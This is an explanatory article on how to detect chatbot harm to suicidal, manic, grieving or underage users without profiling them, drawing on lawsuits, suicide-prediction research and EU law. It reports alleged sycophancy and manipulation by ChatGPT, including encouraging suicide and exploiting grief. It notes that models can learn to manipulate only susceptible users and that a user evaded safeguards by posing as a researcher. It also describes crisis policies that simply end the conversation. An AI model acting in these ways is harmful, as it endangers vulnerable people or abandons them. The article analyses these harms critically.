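# Detecting harm to vulnerable chatbot users without profiling them

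## The problem: finding harm without keeping files on users

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. People use chatbots for homework, computer code and letters, and many also talk to them about loneliness, fear and illness. Some of these people are children or are in the middle of a crisis, and a reply that would leave most adults unharmed can seriously harm them. A *vulnerable user* is someone at higher risk than most people of being harmed by a given reply because of age, a lasting condition or a temporary crisis.

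The obvious way to find harm to vulnerable users is to work out who they are and keep a record of it. That record would consist of *sensitive traits*, which are facts about a person, such as age, health or sexuality, that can do serious harm if exposed or misused. Compiling it would usually be *profiling*, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a particular person. The question is how much harm anyone can detect without profiling.

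Nobody knows exactly how many vulnerable people use chatbots. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that up to one in eight US adolescents have turned to chatbots for help with their mental health. Human care is often expensive or hard to get, while a chatbot answers at any hour and seems to offer privacy without judgement. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of its users, or 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans. A similar number were so attached to the chatbot that their health or relationships suffered, and about 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania.

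### Three harms

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. It does most people little harm, as when a chatbot praises a weak essay. But when someone is losing touch with reality, agreement can strengthen their delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a lawsuit about a man with bipolar disorder who shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. The suit alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

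*Manipulation* means steering people by exploiting a need or weakness instead of giving them honest reasons. Loneliness and grief can make people vulnerable to it. Mariah Hill, who is suing OpenAI, longed to communicate with a loved one who had died. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that represents her, alleges that ChatGPT exploited this longing over several months to keep her in conversation, and that she developed psychosis as a result.

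The two harms overlap. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the complaints treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company works to manipulate users and make them dependent. The courts can judge OpenAI's motives, but someone trying to detect the harm has only the text of the conversation, which looks the same whether or not anyone at the company wanted the effect.

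*Dangerous advice to a child* is harder to detect from the text. A 13-year-old might ask for a diet to lose weight and receive a strict plan that would suit a heavy adult under a doctor's care. The plan may contain no errors, but it is dangerous because of the reader's age, which the child may not have mentioned.

### Two deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Two cases have shaped public discussion of these harms. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, most made by other users. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that he died as a result of long and deeply intimate exchanges with Character.AI's chatbots. In January 2026, before any jury had weighed the allegations, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to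 settle her suit and those of several other families. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the federal court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it. When Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) described the suit as settled.

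Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he got around its warnings by giving false explanations.

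In the Raine complaint, Adam's parents allege that OpenAI already had an automated system that scored messages for self-harm content, and that the company did nothing even though the system repeatedly flagged his messages. If they are right, the failure was in the company's response rather than in detection.

The Raine case is still open. In February, a San Francisco Superior Court judge joined it with eleven other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection (*Order Re*, 2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter rules of product liability. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge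 maps path forward*, reported from a July hearing that the litigation could last for years.

### Where to look for harm

The Raines found their son's chatbot conversations on his phone after he died. To find harm sooner, someone has to look for it in tests or in live use.

In a test, an *evaluator*, who may work inside or outside the company, sends the chatbot prepared messages under controlled conditions and grades the replies. The evaluator might play a lonely widower for forty turns, or have another model play him, and check whether the chatbot encourages him to see his friends or to keep talking to it. The test uses no real person's private information and can be run before release. But the evaluator finds only the behavior that the test happens to provoke. Real users ramble and come back at three in the morning, and a chatbot may behave differently after a thousand messages than it did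 in the first ten.

A *monitor* is an automated system that examines real conversations after a chatbot is released. It can detect harms that evaluators didn't anticipate, sometimes while there is still time to help. To do so, it has to process what people wrote believing they were alone with the chatbot.

Both approaches use the same tools. A *classifier* is a model that assigns a text to a category, such as "possible suicidal thoughts". It typically produces a score, and its operator sets the threshold above which a score counts as positive. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or labels a text according to a written question, such as whether a reply endorses a false belief. A *flag* is a classifier's positive result on a message, reply, conversation or account.

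*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, and *recall* is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision, because the classifier flags more people who are in danger and also more who aren't, such as someone writing a crime novel.

Precision also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the thing sought is among everything examined. Take OpenAI's figure of 0.15% and a million users, of whom 1,500 express suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. (Both percentages are invented, and they are fairly generous.) It produces 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 false ones, so its precision is about 12%. The general rule is:

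precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 740 for half of the flags to be correct at the same recall. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At the 1 in 100 rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about eight million of them every week.

Recognising that someone is expressing suicidal thoughts is also much easier than predicting what that person will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. The harm from a false flag depends on the response it triggers. A helpline number under a reply does almost no harm to a wrongly flagged user, but a police visit can do a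 great deal. Stakeholders and people with lived experience of suicide and self-harm told Saltz and Leibowicz that such interventions are often fraught, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence.

### The dilemma

A detector with more information about the user may catch more harm. The strongest predictor of suicide is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that most AI systems have no access to this history. A monitor with a record of a user's crisis last month could treat "I'm just tired of everything" differently from one without that record. A record of the user's age would settle the case of the 13-year-old and the diet.

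Keeping files on users' health would help more in some cases than in others. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father is suing OpenAI, had no history of mental health problems, according to his lawyers at Tech Justice Law. If that is accurate, a file on his health would have been empty, and the only warning signs were in his conversations.

Whatever its benefits, the record creates risks, most obviously a leak. A list of users whom a company believes to be suicidal, psychotic or under age would be valuable to blackmailers and people who prey on children. A leak would hurt the people on the list, including those the classifier had flagged wrongly, who would make up 88% of it at a precision of 12%.

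The company or a later owner can also use the record for new purposes. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports on a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of taking "highly sensitive" data from millions of young users without valid consent and training its models on it. The lawyers who asked the San Francisco Superior Court to join the ChatGPT cases say the product's memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" and was among the features that made users dependent on it. A company that knows a person's weak points can use them to manipulate that person as easily as to protect them. Character.AI is looking for a buyer in a court-supervised sale, and any records it holds on its teenage users could pass to the new owner.

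Monitoring may also deter people who know or suspect that they are being watched. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people with experience of suicidal crises avoid helplines because a call might lead to an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward. This testimony is about telephone helplines, but it is a reasonable guess that it applies to chatbots too, since much of their appeal is that they seem private. If monitoring drove these people away, it would record fewer crises even though no fewer were happening.

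Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints the eight states filed in October accuse OpenAI of collecting and using children's data without proper consent, and also of failing to take appropriate steps to find out whether its users are children. Both accusations can be fair, but fixing the second problem can worsen the first. To find out which users are children, a company has to learn something about every user, including adults, and the easiest way to do that involves collecting or using more of children's data without proper consent.

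Methods of detection differ a good deal in how hard they press on this conflict, and four questions bring out the differences:

- **What does it read?** A method may need one reply from the chatbot, the user's own messages, a year of conversations, or a photograph of a face.
- **What does it infer?** "This reply encourages a delusion" is a judgement about a text. "This user has bipolar disorder" is a judgement about a person, and it can be false.
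- **What does it keep?** A flag can vanish when the conversation ends, or stay attached to an account for years.
- **Who sees it?** The result may stay inside the software, or it may reach a company's reviewers, a parent, the police or a court.

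## What makes a user vulnerable, and whether a detector must know it

Some causes of vulnerability last much longer than others. Childhood lasts eighteen years, bipolar disorder usually lasts for life, and a suicidal crisis may pass within hours. A record that a user is vulnerable is useful only while the vulnerability lasts, so how much is lost by not keeping one depends on how long that is.

### Traits, states and situations

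The traditional approach treats vulnerability as a trait of certain groups. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of ethics for research on human subjects, listed racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) reviews the objections to such labels. Labelling can lead researchers to exclude whole groups from studies, including children and people with mental illness, and doctors then know less about how to treat them. If the list grows to include nearly everyone, it no longer helps anyone decide whom to protect.

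Their own taxonomy sorts vulnerability by its source. *Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people, and it varies with age and health. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as a flood that drives a family out of its home. This vulnerability may last weeks if the family is insured, or be permanent if the family is poor. Both kinds can be *dispositional*, meaning that the potential for harm exists but nothing has triggered it, or *occurrent*, meaning that the person is in need now. Everyone is dispositionally vulnerable to hunger, but few people in rich countries are occurrently so. A teenager is dispositionally vulnerable to bad advice about dieting from the day they open an account, but may be occurrently vulnerable on only a single evening.

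The philosopher Florencia Luna replaces labels with *layers*, which a person can acquire and shed one at a time. In *Vulnerable data subjects*, Malgieri and Niklas (2020) summarize her view that everyone is vulnerable, but some people have more layers than others. A layer may do no harm until some condition activates it. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* calls these conditions "triggers". One layer can also set off others, as when a grieving person stops sleeping and then loses their job.

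*Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* gives the idea some support from fieldwork in parts of Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam. The researchers wanted to recruit the most vulnerable people, so they asked local informants who those people were. The informants mostly listed groups, and the researchers came to think that such lists may have missed people.

A chatbot's reply can itself trigger a user's vulnerability. Rogers and colleagues discuss the philosopher Robert Goodin, who held that people are always vulnerable *to* someone in particular, with respect to some particular threat. *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability* (Armstrong, 2017) likewise treats vulnerability as a disposition that depends partly on a person's surroundings, much as a key's power to open a door depends on the lock. If that is right, a file on the user leaves out the surroundings that their vulnerability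 partly depends on.

Malgieri and Niklas apply Luna's layers to European data protection law, where regulators link vulnerability to an imbalance of power between a person and the organisation that processes their data. Malgieri's later book, as Winau explains in *Book review* (2024), argues that a company should recognise when it is probably dealing with vulnerable people and adapt to those situations, without analysing the individuals. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank whose industry backers would benefit from lighter rules, warns that legal duties towards "vulnerable groups" could push companies into more invasive profiling. The worry is still reasonable, because a company can't give a group special treatment without finding out who belongs to it.

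Protection can also create vulnerability, which Rogers and colleagues call *pathogenic*. Their main example is the Australian government's emergency intervention in the Northern Territory, which followed a 2007 report on the sexual abuse of children in Aboriginal communities. They argue that the intervention treated whole communities as less than competent and left them more vulnerable. Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026), in *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*, describe a smaller case. A journalist who wanted evidence for stricter regulation asked one of them to count the children in money-making family videos on YouTube, using facial recognition and emotion detection. Counting the children would have required the software to find, label and track them, which is much of what the journalist objected to. Similarly, a list of suicidal users made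 to protect them would leave them more vulnerable if it leaked.

### What clinicians can predict

Suicide is a good test of how well a person's record can predict harm, because researchers have spent half a century trying to predict it from facts about people. Even the strongest predictors, past attempts and self-harm, are weak. *Suicide risk assessment* describes a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier research) by Franklin and colleagues of 365 studies that followed people over time. No single factor did much better than chance. *Predicting Lifetime Suicide Attempts in a Community Sample of Adolescents* gives the "area under the curve" for suicide attempts as between 0.49 and 0.61. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to attempt suicide scores higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

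Although clinicians combine many factors, *Suicide risk assessment* concludes that prediction is not yet good enough to be clinically useful for an individual.

*Risk and protective factors for suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*, a recent meta-analysis of studies of Chinese university students, found that earlier self-harm without suicidal intent roughly doubled the odds of a suicide attempt, while earlier attempts had no statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence against the usual view that past attempts predict later ones. The estimated effect of earlier attempts was nearly as large, at 1.87 times the odds, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 4.61 is compatible with either no effect or a very large one.

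Risk also changes faster than most records do. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation. Studies that question people repeatedly by smartphone have found large swings in suicidal thoughts within hours. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* describes 54 people with a recent suicide attempt who answered questions four times a day for 28 days. About a third of their ratings of suicidal thoughts differed from the previous rating by at least one standard deviation. *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* found substantial swings in 51 young psychiatric inpatients who answered seven times a day for a week. Both groups were already at high risk, so the thoughts of ordinary chatbot users may be steadier.

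A risk label can mislead in both directions. Someone labeled "low risk" may act on thoughts they never mentioned, and someone labeled "high risk" may have recovered but still suffer from how institutions treat them. Saltz and Leibowicz write that mental health professionals disagree about how far they should assess risk, if at all. They add that most AI systems have no access to a user's medical history and no safe way to ask about it that complies with American health privacy law. Even with the full history, a detector would still have to read the current conversation to find out whether the user is in danger now.

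### Four users

Four invented users show how loosely traits and danger fit together.

A 17-year-old who asks a chatbot for help with quadratic equations is unlikely to be harmed by the exchange, even though almost any list of vulnerable groups includes minors. An accurate record of the user's age would not help a detector at this point. It could help later, since Adam Raine also started out using a chatbot for schoolwork.

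Suppose a woman's husband died last week. She may be very vulnerable to a chatbot that offers to speak in his voice, but a health file on her would be empty because she has no diagnosis and no history of crisis. She will probably mention the death because she wants to talk about it. In a year or two she may be coping well, and a flag still on her account would be out of date.

A nurse who is in no danger might ask a chatbot how an overdose of a common painkiller damages the liver. Someone planning suicide might ask the same question in the same words and lie about the reason. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got past a chatbot's safeguards while suicidal by claiming to be a student doing research. Proof that a user is a nurse wouldn't rule out the risk either, because nurses can be suicidal too.

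The fourth user is in mania, the phase of bipolar disorder that brings high energy and inflated confidence. He has slept for four hours in three days and wants help putting his savings into a new company. He feels better than he ever has, so he has no distress to show. A stranger may take him for an ordinary enthusiastic founder, but a friend who knew him last month would be alarmed. A health record would help him more than the other three users, but it would also follow him into the years when he is well and his business plans are sound. *Shared decision making in mental health* warns that the label "vulnerable" can lead to stigma and overprotection, partly because people who share a diagnosis may be vulnerable in different ways or not at all.

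### The argument for doing without a record

The case against keeping a record of traits has three premises:

1. The harmful act takes place in the conversation.
2. The conversation carries enough signs to recognise it.
3. Where signs are missing, caution toward everyone covers the gap.

If all three hold, nobody needs the record. A detector can still use whatever the user has just typed, because the argument applies only to records. If a girl writes that she is 13, the chatbot can decline to give her the diet, and a monitor can check that it did, without either keeping her age afterwards.

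The harmful act nearly always takes place in the conversation, since a chatbot harms its users mainly through what it writes to them. But the same words can harm one reader and not another, so what makes them harmful may not appear in the text.

This matters less for sycophancy than it seems to. A chatbot that tells a user he is a prophet has written something false, whoever he is. His illness affects how much damage the reply does, but an evaluator can mark the reply as faulty without knowing about the illness. The 13-year-old's diet, however, would be good advice for some adults, so an evaluator can't find the fault by studying the reply alone. For dangerous advice to a child, then, the first premise is true but doesn't help.

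Some manipulation is visible in a single message, such as when a chatbot begs a lonely user not to log off. But dependence can also build up over months through messages that are each harmless, and a detector then needs the whole history to find it. A company that keeps months of intimate messages to look for this pattern holds something very like the health file it was trying to avoid. Testing is also difficult because models can learn to manipulate only the users who are susceptible to it.

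**The conversation carries enough signs.** One objection is that people conceal distress. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts had not told others about them. Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, found that about 24% of 1,074 Americans who had ever had such thoughts had told nobody. The second figure may be lower partly because people looking back over a lifetime have had longer to tell someone. Black and Hispanic participants were less likely than white ones to have told anyone, so a detector that relies on disclosure may work less well for them.

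These figures are about telling other people, and people may tell a chatbot more. According to *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), people who use language models for mental health support often give the "illusion of privacy" and the lack of stigma as reasons. OpenAI's weekly figure of 1.2 million also suggests that many people do tell a chatbot. Health records would not reliably fill in what users conceal, because people hide things from doctors too. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure* cites a study in which half of the over-60s with suicidal thoughts had not disclosed them to a health care provider during treatment, so their medical files would not mention those thoughts.

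Many signs are indirect. Saltz and Leibowicz give examples such as a person's sense of being a burden or of not belonging, which someone can express without mentioning death. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six leading models tested by Mpathic, a Seattle company, mostly avoided dangerous answers to questions about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Clinicians led the design of these tests, so a trained reader could presumably have found the signs. If so, the models had trouble reading the conversation, and a file on the user would not directly address that.

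In some cases, though, the signs really are missing. Ellenhorn's disguise is one example. Another is early mania, when a chatbot's flattery can do great harm but the user's messages may show only excitement. A child who asks for a diet without mentioning school or parents may also give no clue to their age. The second premise fails in all these cases, so the argument has to rest on caution instead.

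How well caution toward every user works depends on how much it burdens the people who don't need it. For sycophancy and manipulation the burden is small, so universal caution makes up for much of the information a detector lacks. A chatbot that asks hard questions about a plan to spend someone's savings helps a well-rested founder too, and it gives the man in mania some protection without anyone having to know his diagnosis. That may not be enough for him, since a friend would also tell him to call his doctor. Similarly, users lose nothing worth having if a chatbot stops pleading with them to stay.

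Treating everyone alike also avoids singling out a user as ill, because every user sees the same gentle question. Rogers and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher John O'Neill, argue that depending on others is less humiliating when everyone accepts that they are vulnerable too.

Too much caution can do more harm in a suicidal crisis. The most cautious response is to break off and show a helpline number. In February 2026, Google's published policy for its Gemini chatbot was close to this, with the model redirecting the user to crisis resources and ending the conversation. OpenAI also emphasised crisis lines, but had ChatGPT offer "grounding" exercises as well, such as naming things one can see and hear. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis amounts to abandoning them and may itself harm them. In Rogers and colleagues' terms, the safeguard would then be a source of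 pathogenic vulnerability.

The best reply is that a chatbot can be cautious and still keep talking. Crisis hotlines use a method called "Question, Persuade, Refer", which ordinary people can learn. The helper asks whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves, persuades them to accept help and tells them where to find it. A chatbot could do much the same for anyone whose messages are worrying. A user who was only tired would have to answer one unnecessary question.

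This reply doesn't help people who need information. To protect a 13-year-old it can't identify, a chatbot would have to refuse to give any adult a strict diet or ask every user's age, and a child could lie about it. When the harm is dangerous advice to a child, the second and third premises both fail.

Malgieri's approach would limit the downside by attaching caution to situations, so that the chatbot takes extra care with a question about extreme dieting or overdoses but not with one about algebra. But Winau points out that it leaves unclear whether the safeguards must apply to everyone in the situation, including those who aren't vulnerable, and what to do when people in the same situation need different safeguards. The nurse needs a full answer about the painkiller, and so does a father whose toddler has just swallowed some, but a suicidal student who asks in the same words needs the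 chatbot to leave out the details.

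## What counts as profiling

A chatbot must detect questions about overdoses before it can take extra care with them. Whether detection alone counts as profiling depends on which of five acts the word covers, and people often confuse these acts.

### Five acts

Suppose a user types, "I hurt myself again last night and I haven't told anyone."

1. *Reading.* The chatbot processes the message, as it must in order to answer. A monitor may process it too. The words reveal something about the user's health even if no software takes any notice of it.
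2. *Inferring.* A classifier scores the message as probable self-harm, and the system concludes that this user self-harms. The conclusion can be false, since the line might come from a short story.
3. *Storing.* The company keeps the score, or just the message, after the conversation ends.
4. *Linking.* The company attaches what it kept to an account, an email address or a phone. A note that somebody hurt themselves becomes a note about one person.
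5. *Acting.* The chatbot gives a helpline number, a reviewer opens the conversation, or the company alerts a parent. It could also use the inference to choose an advertisement.

A company can act on a user's messages, store them, or infer something from them without doing all three. A chatbot that asks whether the user is safe and keeps no record of the exchange has acted without storing anything. A company may also store years of messages and never infer anything from them. A leak can expose someone only if the company has stored something that points to them, but police can be sent to the wrong house even if the company keeps no lasting record.

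Linking can also happen without much thought. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded where the data went. Seventeen shared data with at least one outside company. Fifteen passed on the conversation's web address or identifier, and three sent the text itself to Microsoft Clarity, a service that replays what visitors do on a page. Several also exposed the user's name or email address. An identifier contains no health data, but its recipient can use it to link other information to the same chat. The researchers used a single prompt in Chrome, which didn't block trackers. The private modes that some chatbots offer cut the sharing substantially.

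### What European law covers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), processing personal data becomes profiling when the data is used to infer something about a person. Article 4(4) of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of a natural person. Its examples are analysing or predicting someone's health, behaviour, reliability, interests, personal preferences, economic situation, performance at work, and location or movements.

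The definition of profiling does not require storage. Article 4(2) counts "consultation" and "use" of data as processing, so an inference that is discarded within a second can still be profiling. The data must concern a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, but a message typed into a logged-in account easily meets that test. Guessing a user's age from their messages is profiling, but answering a message need not be, because the chatbot can process the words without evaluating the person who wrote them.

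It is harder to say whether the label "this message mentions self-harm" counts as profiling. When users write about themselves, the label describes their health as well as the text, and a court would probably take that into account. A company could still argue that the label evaluates nobody because it describes a text.

Health data get extra protection. Article 9(1) of the GDPR, as published on EUR-Lex, prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data: data about health, sex life or sexual orientation; data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; and biometric data used to identify someone. Health includes mental health, but age is not on the list.

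The prohibition has ten exceptions, but a self-harm monitor doesn't easily meet the conditions of the most promising ones. Explicit consent is the obvious choice, but users must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it, and someone in crisis may well do so. Another exception protects a person's "vital interests", but only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most adults who can type coherent sentences are capable. The exception for health care requires a professional bound by secrecy. The cleanest solution may be for a government to pass a law that permits monitoring on grounds of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards.

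Article 9 can apply even if a user does not state a sensitive trait outright. The leading case is *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided on 1 August 2022. Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their private interests, including information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and the declarations were published online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports that the applicant had not filed a declaration and faced a sanction.

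Anyone who reads a partner's name beside the declarant's can usually work out whether the couple are of the same sex, although a name isn't a special category of data. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the court held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly the sexual orientation of a natural person" counts as processing special category data.

That deduction takes one step, and language models make much longer and less certain ones. The court later accepted some uncertainty in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), holding that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even though the customer may be buying it for someone else. By the same reasoning, a message that probably describes the user's own self-harm would be health data even if it turned out to be fiction. If courts apply this reasoning in full, almost any long chat history will fall under Article 9, because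 a model can guess something sensitive from it.

A leaked draft of the European Commission's 2025 "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology law, would have limited the special categories to data that reveal a trait directly, which would have undone much of *OT*. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that the final proposal left out this change.

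The rest of the GDPR proposal is still under negotiation. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data but allow some use of sensitive data to train AI models, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so the existing definition of profiling and the special categories of data apply for now.

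The campaign group noyb objects most to a new article on AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the member states' text would make nearly any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the Commission's version more narrowly, as confirming that AI developers can rely on "legitimate interests", one of the ordinary grounds for processing under Article 6. If the Commission's version does only that, a self-harm monitor would still need an exception from Article 9.

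### A ban that rewards noticing

By contrast, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" (quoted on the Oxford University Press blog, 2024). The ban applies if the system has the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

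Because effects count, a company can break the law if its chatbot exploits lonely teenagers, even if the company never meant it to. The most direct way to check for this is to compare how teenagers and adults fare, which requires knowing which users are teenagers. Breaking any of the Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Still, the ban doesn't require anyone to profile users. A chatbot that never pleads with users to stay online doesn't exploit lonely teenagers in that way, and the company can show this by testing it with simulated teenagers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that complying with the GDPR can help a company show that it complies with this ban. A regulator would presumably not expect the company to collect users' health data unlawfully to prove its compliance.

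The ban also protects fewer people than it might appear to. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, ties "disability" to the definition in an earlier EU directive, which covers long-term impairments. The man with bipolar disorder probably qualifies, but the woman whose husband died last week and someone in a suicidal crisis that passes by morning may not. A company that looked only for the vulnerabilities named in Article 5(1)(b) could therefore miss both of them.

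Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They add two bans after point (b), one on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on those that make child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Neither ban changes what a company may infer about a chatbot's users. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), which is a different purpose from finding users in crisis.

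### Inference that nobody asked for

For years, language models have been good at guessing people's traits from what they write. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave several models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre at junctions, pointed to Melbourne.

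Staab's team asked the models to guess, but Yida Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that a chatbot can estimate a user's traits without being asked. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a LLaMA 2 chat model (the numbers it computes while processing text) and used them to read its estimate of the user's age, gender, education and social class. When they altered the estimate, the replies changed, so the model was doing some of the inferring as it read.

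It is hard to forbid inference altogether, because if every internal estimate a chatbot makes about its user counted as profiling, nearly every conversation would involve profiling. The GDPR's definition requires *using* data to evaluate someone, and an estimate that nobody extracts arguably doesn't meet it. A company that attaches a classifier to read the estimate is clearly profiling.

Removing what users say about themselves gives only partial protection. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their age, gender and country. A language model classified 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. By its count, about one message in 25 concerned the user's mood or state of mind, one in 200 their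 mental health, and one in 200 their age. These figures may be too high because the model was instructed to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise, so it might have counted a nurse's question about overdoses as a disclosure.

The researchers then removed messages in which users described themselves outright, such as "I am a single mom of two". They gave what remained of 1,057 histories to Llama 3.3, a freely available model from 2024, and asked it to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

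| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Simpler statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model needed only the first 5% of the history for at least half of the users whose country or gender it settled on correctly. The country score is less alarming than it looks, because Brazilians tend to write in Portuguese and the filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, not every place name. The language model was only barely better than the simpler model at inferring age.

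Llama's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to label users who asked technical questions as men and users who wrote fluent English as Americans. It labelled 165 of 360 women as men, assigned about half of the Pakistanis to the wrong country, and didn't correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

Zaman and Garimella didn't test whether a model can infer health, so their results don't show how well it can spot an illness that a user never mentions. The traits they tested that come closest to Article 9 are religion and voting preference, which the model also guessed for a group of 212 Indian participants, with F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.52. The score for religion may mean little, because India is about 80% Hindu, and if the group was too, guessing "Hindu" every time would also have scored 0.71.

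### The norms of the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which she set out in a 2004 article and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. This test doesn't depend on whether anyone has drawn an inference. She describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. If a patient tells a doctor about self-harm in confidence, the doctor may consult a specialist, but telling the patient's employer would break that confidence, even if the employer had already guessed.

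Nissenbaum thinks breaking a norm can be justified, since a new practice may serve the purposes of the setting better than the old one. The GDPR contains part of this idea. When a company wants to use data for a new purpose without consent or a specific law, Article 6(4) requires it to consider, among other things, the context in which it collected the data.

Samaritans Radar shows how an inference can violate these norms even when the underlying text is public. Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched the app in October 2014. People who signed up received an email when someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase that suggested distress, such as "hate myself". The app didn't notify the person who had posted the tweet.

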